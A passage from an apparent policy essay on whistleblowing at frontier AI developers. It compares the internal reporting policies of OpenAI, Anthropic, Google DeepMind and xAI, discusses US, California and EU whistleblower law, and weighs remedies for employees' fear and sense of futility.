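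A similar system might suit the engineer better than a whistleblower hotline, because she isn't accusing anybody of anything. She has seen something odd and would like to know whether other developers have seen it too. Competing AI developers would need several things to make it work:

- **A neutral operator.** It could not be a developer, a customer or an agency with the power to punish them, and it would need staff who understand frontier models.
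- **Permission to report.** Developers would have to exempt these reports from their confidentiality agreements and promise not to discipline anyone for filing one. In aviation the regulator offers leniency, but an engineer is more afraid of her employer.
- **Better disguises.** Thousands of crews fly similar routes, whereas only a few companies train frontier models. An account of an unusual failure could reveal the company, and perhaps the engineer, even without names.
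- **Limits on publication.** Some reports would describe ways to break a model's safeguards, so the operator would have to share them only with developers that could fix the problem.

Developers would also have to believe that their rivals were reporting honestly. A company that shared fifty embarrassing failures while its competitors shared two might look like the most dangerous. Publishing only combined figures at first would help.

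### What AI developers have adopted

OpenAI was the first major AI developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, after a public dispute over its nondisclosure agreements. It announced a revised version in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Employees may raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policy, and can use a 24-hour line to do so anonymously. The compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some may go to the board's audit committee. The policy bans retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies.

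OpenAI also answered detailed questions from the Future of Life Institute in 2025. It said its whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. xAI, which makes the Grok models, described much weaker protections. Its policy was not public and did not allow anonymous reports, and its human resources department needed management's approval to investigate. But xAI said its policy covered misleading statements to regulators, the public or evaluators, and OpenAI did not claim that its own policy did.

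Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024, the Responsible Scaling Policy, let staff anonymously report breaches of that policy to the executive responsible for it, with a route to the board if the complaint was about that executive. In late 2025 Transformer reported that the company was about to publish a fuller whistleblowing policy. Google's public code of conduct tells employees to speak up if they see something that isn't right, but AIWI's *AI Companies*, a comparison of six developers, found no public whistleblowing policy at Google DeepMind.

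The table uses the companies' own descriptions, which date from 2024 for Anthropic, 2025 for xAI, and 2025 and 2026 for OpenAI.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anonymous reports** | Yes | Yes, for breaches of its safety policy | Not public | No |
| **Who receives them** | Company departments, the board or an outside party | The executive in charge of the safety policy, or the board | Not public | Human resources |
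| **Covers conduct that is lawful but dangerous** | Yes | If it breaches the safety policy | Not public | Yes |
| **Publishes outcomes** | No | No | No | No |

The last row is the most discouraging, because none of the six companies that AIWI compared published what happened to the reports it received. By contrast, AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54 percent of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing. OpenAI and xAI also told the Future of Life Institute that they had no deadlines for acknowledging or resolving a report. An employee therefore has little way of knowing whether a report would change anything. A company with few reports might have to combine several years of them to avoid exposing people, but it could at least say how many led to a change.

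Staff may also doubt that the process is as safe as it sounds. One former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically hear if an employee took whistleblowing training.

OpenAI's policy encourages staff to raise concerns but forbids them to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Its announcement gives no examples of the difference, and after the dismissals of October 2026, staff have good reason to want some. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that the result of a safety test, such as a finding of serious risk, may not be a trade secret even if the method is. A short list of such cases would help staff more than another promise that the company welcomes debate.

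### What the law protects

US law has a gap where AI safety concerns are most likely to fall. Wilson and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, note that 44 states protect employees from dismissal for acting in the public interest, but that courts have required employees to identify a specific law their employer broke. Building a dangerous model may not break any law. Federal securities law protects people who report that a company misled its investors, so employees have had to present safety concerns as a kind of fraud. A company that made no promises about safety would therefore have less to fear from whistleblowers than one that did.

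California partly filled this gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law protects employees of frontier developers who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

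Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized information about the reports it receives. These two rules are unusual because they address the belief that speaking up is futile as well as the fear of doing so.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors, as well as recruiters or product engineers who happen to notice a problem. The engineer who tests models may well qualify, but a few unexplained false reports probably don't amount to a specific danger of catastrophe. She is asking for time to collect evidence, and the law would protect her best once she had it.

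A 2019 European Union directive protects people, including contractors and former employees, who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Companies must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive does not cover conduct that is dangerous but not a breach. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to do so can be a breach. In late 2025, the EU also opened a secure online tool for reporting concerns about AI.

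In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with some bipartisan support. It would protect people who report that a company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had not broken the law. They could sue the company in federal court if the Department of Labor did not decide their case within 180 days. According to Transformer in late 2025, Congress was unlikely to pass new protections soon.

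The time limit matters because legal protection can come too late to help much. The law already prohibits retaliation against aviation workers, but the government took nearly four years to investigate the complaint of John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing, and another three years passed before he testified, according to Wilson and colleagues. He died during the deposition, before his case was resolved. Legal protection also does little for people who don't know they have it. One AI employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have broken a confidentiality agreement.

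### Fear and futility

Fear is more closely tied to silence, while a sense of futility is more closely tied to a lack of voice, so a company needs to know which problem it has before choosing a remedy.

| Remedy | Effect on fear | Effect on futility |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one meetings | Small reduction within the team | Reduction only if the manager acts on what he hears |
| Speaking-up training | Uncertain | None, unless it also changes how leaders respond |
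| Devil's advocate | None for people with real doubts | Little, since listeners may discount the argument |
| Anonymous hotline | Reduction if people trust it | Reduction only if the company responds |
| Aviation-style reporting | Large reduction, if the promises hold | Reduction, because people see alerts and lessons |
| Whistleblower law | Some reduction, though cases are slow | Little, apart from required updates and feedback |

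Most of these remedies mainly target fear. In the earlier calculation, a hotline or a law lowers c, what a person stands to lose by speaking, but does little to raise q, the chance that speaking changes the outcome. A company could raise q by requiring a named person to answer every safety concern in writing, with a reason, before a release. Managers would sometimes write poor answers, but the engineer who raised the concern could show those to the board.

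Nobody appears to have tested this rule at an AI developer, though it would be easy. A company could require written answers in a random half of its release reviews, then compare the two halves by how many concerns staff raised and how many problems turned up later that nobody had mentioned.
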